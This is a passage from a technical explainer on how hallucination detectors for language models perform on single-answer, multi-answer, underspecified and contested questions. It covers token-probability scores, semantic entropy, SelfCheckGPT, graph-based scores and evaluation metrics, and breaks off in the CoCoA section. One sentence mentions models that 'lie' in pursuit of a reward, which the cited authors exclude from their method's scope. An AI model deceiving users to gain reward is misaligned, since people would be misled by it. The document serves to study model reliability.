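# How hallucination detectors perform on factual, ambiguous and contested questions

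## What the detectors try to catch, and the kinds of question they face

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. The resulting text can be fluent but false, and researchers call such text a hallucination. A hallucination detector takes a question and a model's answer and returns a score for how suspect the answer is. Some detectors compare the answer with an outside source such as an encyclopedia. Many use no source and instead treat uncertainty as a sign of error. They estimate uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, or from how far several answers to the same question agree. A detector that does well on quiz questions with one right answer can do badly when a question has several right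 answers, can mean more than one thing, or divides informed people.

### Hallucination and confabulation

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of hallucination from earlier work: "content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition suits tasks like summarising, where the model works from a given document. People now use the word for nearly every way in which a model can be wrong, and Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group these errors together because their causes differ.

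They single out one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random choice of tokens). In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly with KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly with KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from their research group at Oxford, OATML, gives a practical test, which is to ask the question again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

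A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data fails in another way. It gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking again does not reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such consistent errors from confabulation, along with systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They say their method does not guarantee factuality.

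*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) gives the practical reason for relying on uncertainty. Fact-checking tools usually need an external knowledge base, these are generally incomplete, and nobody can build an efficient checker for every task users might bring. A detector without a source cannot check an answer against the world, but it can observe how the model spreads its probability. If a model tends to scatter its probability over several candidates when it lacks a fact, and to concentrate it when it has the fact, then scatter will correlate with error.

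Models are usually more uncertain when they are wrong, but not always. A detector misses a wrong answer that the model gives confidently, because the uncertainty score is low. It also raises a false alarm when an acceptable answer is one of many, because the score is then high. Vashurin and colleagues add that a model's raw probabilities mix several types of uncertainty, some of them irrelevant to whether the answer is true. The clearest example is uncertainty about how to word an answer.

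### Five questions

A **single-answer question** is clear and has exactly one correct answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks. The only correct answer is insulin.

A **multi-answer question** is just as clear, but any of several answers is correct. An example from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) is "Name an animal that lives in the desert", where "camel" and "scorpion" are both correct.

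An **underspecified question** lacks information needed to fix its meaning. For example, "When was that building built?" has a definite answer only once the listener knows which building the speaker means. Researchers often call both multi-answer and underspecified questions "ambiguous", which hides the difference between having many answers and having many meanings.

**Contested questions** are those on which informed people or authorities disagree. Some concern disputed facts, such as "Which river is the longest in the world?" Most reference works list the Nile, but some geographers argue for the Amazon, and the answer depends partly on where one starts measuring. Other contested questions are opinion questions, whose answers depend on values or taste, such as "Should voting be compulsory?"

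### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two sorts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more or better training could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the correct answers themselves, and it remains even for a model that knows everything relevant. Tomov and colleagues make the division exact. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's distribution, in both cases after grouping answers that mean the same thing. Then

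$$\underbrace{CE(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The entropy $H(p^*) = -\sum_i p^*_i \log p^*_i$ measures how spread out the true answers are and is zero when there is only one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $KL(p^* \| p) = \sum_i p^*_i \log (p^*_i / p_i)$ measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when they match. Their sum is the cross-entropy, $CE$.

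For the diabetes question, $p^*$ assigns all its probability to insulin, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term reduces to $-\log p(\text{insulin})$. A model that splits its probability evenly over insulin and three other hormones has an epistemic uncertainty of $\log 4$, about 1.39 in natural logarithms. Now suppose, for simplicity, that exactly four desert animals are acceptable and equally likely. A model that splits its probability evenly over those four matches $p^*$, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero and its aleatoric uncertainty is 1.39. Someone who looked only at the two models' answers would see the same amount of scatter in both.

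Someone has to choose $p^*$ for the desert question, though not for the diabetes question, because no fact about deserts makes "camel" the right reply a quarter of the time. Tomov and colleagues estimate such distributions from how often the facts occur together in text. A model that nearly always answers "camel" is far from an even $p^*$, so the formula assigns it high epistemic uncertainty, even though it would never give a wrong answer to a user who asked for one desert animal.

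Underspecified questions fit the division less well. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, treat uncertainty about what a question means as a separate matter, which they call denotational uncertainty. If $q$ is the question, $d$ a possible meaning and $a$ an answer, then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\, P(d \mid q)$$

Suppose a user asks when "that building" was completed, and the phrase is equally likely to mean the Chrysler Building (1930) or the Empire State Building (1931). A model that has both dates right will still put half its probability on each year. The user could remove this uncertainty by naming the building, so Goloburda and colleagues do not classify such questions as aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible by definition. Clarification does not help when a question is already clear but has several correct answers, such as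 "What are the renewable energy sources?", an example from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024).

Contested questions fit even less well. A model that had read every survey of the Nile and the Amazon would still be uncertain which is longer, because the surveys disagree. Its uncertainty would be a kind of ignorance, but one that experts share. No survey could settle whether voting should be compulsory, because people's answers differ with their values.

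### Which response suits which question

These distinctions matter because they call for different behaviour. Goloburda and colleagues say a model should abstain or consult an outside source when it lacks knowledge, can confidently give any valid answer when there are several, and should ask for clarification when the question is unclear. What follows extends this reasoning to contested questions.

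| Question | If the model has the relevant knowledge | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Which hormone is lacking in type 1 diabetes? | Answer: insulin | Abstain, or look it up |
| Name an animal that lives in the desert | Name one, or list several | Abstain, or look it up |
| When was that building built? | Ask which building | Ask which building, then abstain |
| Which river is the longest in the world? | Report the disagreement and what it turns on | Abstain, or look it up |
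| Should voting be compulsory? | Set out the main positions | Say that people disagree, without inventing arguments |

Researchers disagree about how to handle ambiguous questions. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) proposes answering every reading at once, with a reworded question for each answer. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead proposes asking the user a clarifying question. The better choice probably depends on how many readings there are. A system can give two release dates for one film in a sentence, but if a user asks how tall "that building" is, there are too many possible buildings to list.

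A single uncertainty score is not enough to choose among these responses. In the standard arrangement, which Cole and colleagues describe, the system gives its best answer when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Abstaining is sensible when the model lacks the information to answer the hormone question, but unnecessary when it could have named any of a dozen desert animals.

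### How researchers test a detector

In a typical test, researchers have a model answer a set of questions with known answers, then grade each response as right or wrong. The detector scores every response without seeing the grades, and the researchers check whether the wrong ones got higher scores. The invented example below lists five responses, with the most suspect at the top.

| Question and answer | Detector's score | Grade |
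|---|---|---|
| Hormone lacking in type 1 diabetes: "cortisol" | 0.9 | wrong |
| An animal that lives in the desert: "a scorpion" | 0.7 | right |
| Capital of Australia: "Sydney" | 0.6 | wrong |
| Capital of France: "Paris" | 0.3 | right |
| Capital of Japan: "Tokyo" | 0.1 | right |

The most common measure is **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers the detector flags against the share of right answers it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong and three right answers make six pairs. The wrong answer "Cortisol" scores higher than all three right answers and the other, "Sydney", scores higher than two, so five of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that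 guesses at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

The detector ranked one pair in the wrong order, scoring the correct scorpion answer above the wrong Sydney answer. With a threshold of 0.65, it would raise a false alarm on the scorpion and miss Sydney. If the researchers had left out the desert question, the AUROC would have been a perfect 1. A detector's AUROC depends on the test questions, so the same detector can look excellent on one set and mediocre on another.

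The **prediction-rejection ratio (PRR)** measures how much the quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the most uncertain ones. Before any discarding, 60 percent of the five answers are right. Throwing them out from the top leaves 75 percent right, then 67, then 100, then 100. An ideal detector would discard both wrong answers first and reach 100 percent one step sooner. Random discarding would stay at 60 percent on average. The ratio places the detector between these two:

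$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{\text{detector}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}{AUC_{\text{ideal}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $AUC$ is the area under one curve of answer quality. Using the average over the five steps as a simple stand-in for the area, the detector gets 0.803, the ideal 0.870 and random discarding 0.600, so the PRR is about 0.75. Zero means no better than random and 1 means ideal. A detector that tends to discard the good answers falls below zero, and several methods in the benchmark that Vashurin and colleagues ran did so on some tasks. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve once three quarters of the answers are gone, since no real system would reject everything.

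AUROC requires every answer to be either right or wrong. The quality of a summary or a translation comes in degrees, so researchers must choose a cut-off. Vashurin and colleagues complain that these choices have been quite arbitrary and make results from different papers hard to compare. PRR needs no cut-off because it works with graded quality directly.

Both measures also depend on what counts as wrong. Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect confabulations but score their method on all mistakes, including consistent errors that it cannot catch, so they regard their results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. Goloburda and colleagues grade a reply to an underspecified question as correct only if the model asks for clarification or declines to answer. Under that rule, "1930" is a wrong answer to the building question even if the user meant the Chrysler Building.

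### The question sets

Much of the evidence comes from four collections of questions. One is TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), which holds 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. Testers generally treat each question as having one answer, though Cole and colleagues suspect that some are ambiguous.

Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google Search. In its open-domain version, NQ-Open, each question has an answer drawn from Wikipedia. People who type a query do not yet know the answer, so they easily leave out details that matter. Human annotators gave matching answers to NQ-Open's test questions only 49.2 percent of the time. Min and colleagues, who report this figure, attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous questions, but they compared the text of the answers, so they also counted some differences in wording as disagreement.

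AmbigQA examines ambiguity in 14,042 questions from NQ-Open. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question and rewrote the question to fit each answer. For a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, they found a London premiere on 4 November 2001 and a cinema release on 16 November. Over half of the development and test questions had more than one answer. The share was 47 percent in the training questions, where a single annotator handled each question and nobody checked the result, which suggests that people find more ambiguous questions when they look harder.

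MAQA, by Yang and colleagues, contains 2,042 clear questions with full lists of valid answers: 642 on world knowledge, 400 in mathematics and 1,000 that call for commonsense reasoning. Its questions ask for the whole list, such as all the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Goloburda and colleagues reworded 592 of them to ask for only one item, which made them multi-answer questions in the strict sense, where any one valid answer is enough. Those 592 came from Natural Questions, so three of the four collections draw on the same pool of Google queries. A result that repeats across those three is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

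## Detectors that score an answer by its token probabilities

Token-probability detectors use the next-token probabilities that a model already computes as it writes. They need no training, and the simplest ones use only one answer, so they require little extra computation.

### From next-token probabilities to a score

Call the question $x$ and the tokens of the answer $y_1, \dots, y_L$. The model's probability for the whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens $y_{<l}$ already in place:

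$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

**Sequence probability**, as a detector, uses the negative logarithm of this product, so that a higher score means a less probable answer:

$$U_{SP} = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

**Perplexity** divides that sum by the number of tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\right)$$

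A model that picked each token from four equally likely ones would have a perplexity of 4. Some papers use the logarithm of this number instead. Goloburda and colleagues call the average negative log-probability "perplexity", and *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) computes the exponential of that average and then takes its logarithm for numerical stability. This doesn't change a detector's AUROC or PRR, which depend only on the order of the scores.

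**Mean token entropy** also takes account of the tokens the model could have chosen. It measures how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary $V$ at each step, then averages over the steps:

$$U_{MTE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H_l, \qquad H_l = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\log p(v \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Suppose someone asks who wrote *Frankenstein* and the model answers "Mary Shelley". For simplicity, assume that each word is one token and that only two tokens are possible at each step. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

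| Step | Possible tokens | Chosen token | Negative log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary 0.8, Percy 0.2 | Mary | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Shelley 0.9, Wollstonecraft 0.1 | Shelley | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| Total | | | 0.329 | 0.825 |
| Average | | | 0.164 | 0.413 |

The answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which gives a sequence-probability score of 0.329. Its perplexity is the exponential of 0.164, or 1.18, and its mean token entropy is 0.413.

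Suppose the software had instead randomly picked "Percy", the name of Mary Shelley's husband, at step 1, and that "Shelley" then followed with certainty. The wrong answer "Percy Shelley" has a probability of 0.2, a sequence-probability score of 1.61 and a perplexity of 2.24. Both scores correctly rank it as more suspect than "Mary Shelley". But its mean token entropy is only 0.25, lower than the right answer's, because entropy depends on the options at each step, regardless of which one the software picked. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) likewise distinguishes entropy, which is high when many continuations were plausible, from perplexity, which is high when the chosen one was unlikely. Perplexity does better in this made-up example, but on the single-answer questions that Goloburda and colleagues used, mean token entropy did slightly better than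 perplexity with all three of their models.

A model's probability for an answer can also differ from how often users would see it. Cole and colleagues point out that software usually adjusts the probabilities before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. "Mary" would then come up 94 percent of the time at step 1, although the model gave it a probability of 0.8.

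### Wording and length

These scores have two weaknesses even on single-answer questions. The first is that a model spreads its probability over strings of text, and one answer can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of the most populous nation in North America, which a model could correctly name as "USA", "United States" or "United States of America". If the model gives these wordings probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it will always answer correctly. Yet "USA" scores 0.92 nats, the same as an answer that has only one wording and a probability of 0.4.

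Holtzman and colleagues studied multiple-choice tests, where this competition can change which option the model selects. GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability an answer loses to this competition as the total probability of all its wordings minus the probability of the one listed. In the *Frankenstein* example, "Mary Shelley" loses 0.08 to "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley". The competition cannot change the model's selection as long as the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. A hallucination detector has no such margin because it compares scores across different questions, so any probability lost to other wordings makes a correct answer look more suspect.

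One remedy is to correct for how common a phrase is regardless of the question. Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 61.0 to 66.7 percent but lowered it on an easy science test from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. Goloburda and colleagues tested a detector built on a related idea, which compares each token's probability with and without the question. It was the weakest of their token-probability detectors on single-answer questions. Semantic entropy addresses the problem more directly by grouping answers that mean the same thing.

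The second weakness comes from length. Every additional token lowers the probability of the whole sequence, so a long answer can score as more suspect than a bad guess. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a sequence-probability score of 1.03, while a one-token guess at 0.4 scores 0.92. Averaging over the tokens corrects this, but predictable tokens can then hide an uncertain one. Suppose a model wrongly dates the Chrysler Building to 1929 and gives the year a probability of 0.25. As a one-token answer, "1929" has a perplexity of 4. If the model instead writes "The Chrysler Building was completed in 1929", with the other six words at 0.98 each, the perplexity drops to 1.24. The detector would rank that sentence as less suspect than a correct one-token answer at 0.7, which has a perplexity of 1.43.

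This happens because the average gives every token equal weight (*MARS*, 2024), although tokens contribute unequally to a sentence's meaning (*INSIDE*, 2024). In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) found that averaging helped in all but one of their comparisons on translation and speech recognition. They suspect that in the exception, averaging over long sentences masked single tokens on which their models were very uncertain.

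Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how strongly the scores depend on length. They ran 2,000 examples from each of several translation, summarisation and mathematics datasets through Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a straight line to score against output length. Sequence-probability scores rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell, even though both are meant to correct for length. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so the slope there had little to do with errors. On mathematics problems, accuracy tended to fall as outputs grew longer, so perplexity fell when it should have risen. Their correction subtracts the fitted line from each score, then adds back any part of the trend that reflects a real change in quality with length.

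Averaging log-likelihood over an answer's length can remove useful information. *TokUR* (2025) reports that doing so consistently lowered AUROC on three sets of mathematics problems. A longer chain of reasoning has more places to go wrong, and the raw sum reflects this. Short factual answers vary less in length, so the choice between summing and averaging matters less for them, but it still matters for a detector that handles both one-word answers and full sentences.

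### Several correct answers

Suppose a question has $N$ equally good answers, and a model that knows them all gives each the same probability. The probabilities sum to one, so each answer gets $1/N$. Whichever answer the model gives, its score is

$$U_{SP} = -\log \frac{1}{N} = \log N$$

If a model divides its probability equally among ten desert animals, each answer scores $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. If the same model names the author of an obscure novel with a probability of 10 percent, that answer scores $-\log 0.1$, which is also 2.30. The animal is certainly correct, but the named author has a 90 percent chance of being wrong if the model's probabilities are accurate. No threshold can separate the two answers because their scores are the same.

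Goloburda and colleagues, who give this derivation, say the problem affects the other detectors in this family, because they all compute their scores from the same distribution. If all the names are single tokens, both answers have a perplexity of 10. Mean token entropy is 2.30 for the desert question, and also for the novel question if the model splits its remaining 90 percent probability evenly among nine other authors. Sampling more answers does not help, because Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability over several sampled answers, and the average is still $\log N$ when every sample scores $\log N$.

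The score even penalises broader knowledge. A model that can produce only one desert animal, the camel, scores zero when it gives that answer, while a model that can produce twenty with equal probability scores 3.00.

Real models give some correct answers more probability than others. If "camel" gets 0.7 and nine other animals share the remaining 0.3 equally, "camel" scores 0.36 and "scorpion" scores 3.40. Software that always picks the most probable token would answer "camel" and raise no alarm, while a random sample could produce a false alarm on an equally correct answer. $\log N$ is therefore the average score when all $N$ answers are equally likely, and an uneven distribution has a lower average but gives the rarer answers higher scores. Some evidence suggests that real models spread their probability in roughly this way. Goloburda and colleagues cite a finding by Yang and colleagues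 that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the top answer falls while the total probability of the valid answers stays about the same.

### Generic replies to unclear questions

An underspecified question can produce the opposite error. If a user asks when "that building" was completed, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to both 1930 (the Chrysler Building) and 1931 (the Empire State Building), either answer scores 0.69. The model could also reply "in the early 1930s", which is true of both buildings. If it assigns that reply a probability of 0.9, the score drops to 0.11, even though the model has not identified which building the user means.

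Goloburda and colleagues identify this as a general failure of token-probability detectors. When a question has several plausible readings, models often give high probability to a generic reply that suits more than one of them. The resulting low uncertainty score correctly reflects the reply's high probability, but it is misleading when taken as evidence that the question has a settled answer. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that models also tend to give high probability to stock replies such as "I don't know", so a detector can assign a low uncertainty score to an admission of ignorance.

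A middling score is also hard to interpret. A probability of 0.5 for "1930" could reflect uncertainty only about the building's date, or only about which of two buildings the user means. Cole and colleagues concluded from their experiments that answer probabilities help somewhat in assessing epistemic uncertainty but cannot detect uncertainty about what a question means.

### Access to the probabilities

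*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, classifies perplexity as a "gray-box" method because it needs the model's token log-probabilities as well as its text. Sequence probability and perplexity use only the probability of each token the model chose, while mean token entropy requires the probability distribution over all possible tokens at every step.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read its token probabilities. Commercial interfaces often withhold them. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for log-probabilities unless they turn the model's reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6.1 Sol or the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic lets developers send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format through a compatibility layer, which ignores requests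 for log-probabilities, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

Some interfaces return only part of the distribution. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user claims that the company masked the log probabilities of chosen tokens outside the twenty most probable. Omitting the less probable tokens can distort entropy considerably. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) give the example of a sentence about the Bank of Canada's interest rates that can continue with "raise" at 0.6, "cut" at 0.3 or "hold" at 0.1, for an entropy of 0.90. If an interface showed only the first two, a user could not tell whether the missing 0.1 belonged to one token or to a thousand. If it were spread evenly over a thousand, the entropy would be 1.59.

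As a result, much of the evidence on these detectors comes from small open-weight models. Goloburda and colleagues tested models with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters, and warn that proprietary systems may behave differently, particularly on ambiguous input. The $\log N$ result holds for any model that spreads its probability evenly over the valid answers, but outsiders cannot read GPT-6 Astra's probabilities to check how closely it does this. Even access to the probabilities of its final answer might not help much, because a model that reasons first may have settled on an answer before it writes the first visible word.

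Pesaranghader and Li describe two workarounds. One is to sample many outputs and estimate the distribution from how often each token appears, which costs more and gives poor estimates for rare tokens. The other is to have a separate open-weight model compute probabilities for the closed model's text. The score then measures the open-weight model's uncertainty. If its training data lacked a fact that the closed model reliably gets right, it will give a correct answer a low probability.

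## Detectors that compare repeated answers to the same question

Consistency-based detectors ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. They can be used even when the model's token probabilities are hidden. They assume that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while an invented fact will change from one answer to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many texts about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability, so nearly every completion will contain that word. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so each completion may name a different one.

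These detectors only work if the answers are sampled randomly. At a temperature of zero, software always picks the most probable token, so ten answers would be identical even if the model gave several different answers similar probabilities. Researchers often sample at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues believed SelfCheckGPT to be the first hallucination detector that needed neither a source nor token probabilities. They had GPT-3, then a leading model, write a main response at temperature 0 and 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1. The detector compares each sentence of the main response with each of the other 20 responses and averages the results.

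They tried five ways of making the comparison. One of them uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If $r_i$ is a sentence and $S^n$ the $n$-th of $N$ samples, its score is

$$\mathcal{S}_{NLI}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73 percent of them. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is high when a detector finds most of the false sentences without flagging many true ones. Random guessing scores 73 here because that is the percentage of false sentences. The last column is the correlation between the detector's scores and the annotators' scores for whole passages, multiplied by 100.

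| Method | What it measures | AUC-PR | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | How often the samples give different answers to questions about the sentence | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Word counts | How rare the sentence's rarest word is in the samples | 85.6 | 64.7 |
| NLI | How strongly the samples contradict the sentence | 92.5 | 74.1 |
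| Prompt | How often an LLM judges that a sample does not support the sentence | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | Average negative log-probability | 83.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, worst token | Highest negative log-probability | 87.5 | 57.8 |

The NLI and prompt versions clearly beat GPT-3's own probabilities. All the methods were worse at picking out sentences with major errors in passages that were not wholly invented. The prompt version scored 53.2 there, against 38.9 for average token probability and 29.7 for guessing. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3, so a source still helped considerably when a passage mixed true and false statements.

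These results come from one kind of text, written by a model that got nearly three quarters of its sentences wrong, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would find the rarer errors of a current model. The prompt version also has a weakness when there are many true things to write, because it checks whether each sample supports a sentence, and a sample that leaves out a true detail does not support it. A correct but rarely mentioned fact about someone's schooling could therefore score as badly as an invented one.

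### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy gives one score to a question, based on how the sampled answers divide into meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. Add it to a group if the two answers entail each other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too. If it matches no group, start a new one.
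3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, adjusted for length, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If $P(C_i)$ is the share of group $C_i$, the score is

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

The judge that checks for entailment also receives the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing as answers to "What is the capital of France?", but without the question, "Paris" makes no claim and so does not entail the full sentence.

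A simpler version needs no token probabilities. It sets $P(C_i)$ to the fraction of the samples that fall in the group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. Suppose a model names insulin in all ten answers to the diabetes question, in ten different wordings. There is one group with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero. If the ten answers instead split 4-3-3 over three meanings, it is

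$$-(0.4 \log 0.4 + 0.3 \log 0.3 + 0.3 \log 0.3) = 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

Suppose the 4-3-3 split came from asking who wrote an obscure novel with a single author. Each group names a different person, so at least six of the ten answers are wrong. Now suppose the question asked for a desert animal and the groups were "camel", "scorpion" and "fennec fox". All ten answers are correct, but the score is still 1.09 because the formula uses only the group sizes, which are the same in both cases.

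A score of zero can also mislead, because it means only that the answers agree. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Falcon model that was asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff. The model answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins, with a semantic entropy of zero.

### The 2024 evaluation

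Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences) and SVAMP (elementary-school mathematics problems). They drew 400 test questions from each and withheld any accompanying passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Six open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered in full sentences. For each question, the researchers graded one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and measured how well the entropy of ten other samples predicted whether that answer was wrong.

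| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model sees its sampled answers and judges whether its main answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the answers without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression: a classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Each figure is an average over 30 combinations of model and question set. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage might shrink with more capable models.

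The ten-point gain over ungrouped entropy probably depends on answer length, since full sentences can be reworded in many more ways than single words. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answers and took five samples. In their detailed results for two models on four question sets, semantic entropy beat a similar ungrouped entropy in six of eight comparisons, but by less than three points on average. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.657 and 0.778 for semantic entropy with newer models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

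Farquhar and colleagues say in their blog post that semantic entropy misses consistent errors and cases where a model's training does not carry over to a new setting. They also state in their paper that their analysis does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

The method also takes more computation than reading token probabilities. The blog post recommends sampling about five answers and puts the total computation, including the comparisons, at roughly ten times that of a plain answer.

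### Graph-based scores

Semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same group or in different ones. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) object that whether two answers mean the same thing is often a matter of degree. For example, a model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might answer "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another, and these answers are related but not equivalent.

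Their scores treat the answers as points in a graph and give the link between answers $i$ and $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for their similarity. The simplest score, called the degree matrix, is one minus the average weight over all pairs of the $M$ answers, counting each answer's perfect similarity to itself:

$$U_{Deg} = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_{ij}$$

If ten answers split 4-3-3 and the similarity of each pair is either 0 or 1, 34 of the 100 pairs match and the score is 0.66. If there are two answers, "Olympia" and "Greece", with a similarity of 0.5, the score is 0.25, halfway between the scores for two identical answers (0) and two unrelated ones (0.5).

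Another of their scores works as a soft count of meanings. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the weights whose eigenvalues show how far the graph falls into separate clusters:

$$U_{EigV} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

The 4-3-3 split gives exactly 3, and the pair "Olympia" and "Greece" gives 1.33. Goloburda and colleagues explain that eccentricity, another score, turns the same graph into coordinates and measures how far the answers lie from their centre. Kernel language entropy is high when the graph has many disconnected clusters, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Once a detector has the pairwise comparisons, calculating more scores takes little extra computation, so *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines several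 into one.

The choice of similarity measure matters for questions with more than one correct answer. Lin and colleagues measure similarity either by how strongly two answers entail each other or by how little they contradict each other. "A camel lives in the desert" and "A scorpion lives in the desert" do not entail each other, but they are compatible. A score based on contradiction could in principle link them while still separating answers that name different authors for the same novel. This depends on the NLI model, which may label two different short answers to one question as contradictory.

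### CoCoA: combining samples with token probabilities

A single score for a question can hide differences between its answers. If eight of ten sampled answers share one meaning and the other two each have a different one, the semantic entropy is 0.64 whichever answer the user sees. Lin and colleagues distinguished uncertainty, a property of the question, from confidence, a property of a particular answer, and found that confidence better predicted whether an answer was correct.

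Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, score the particular answer $y_*$ by multiplying its token-based uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to the samples:

$$U_{CoCoA} = u(y_*) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (1 - g_{*i})$$

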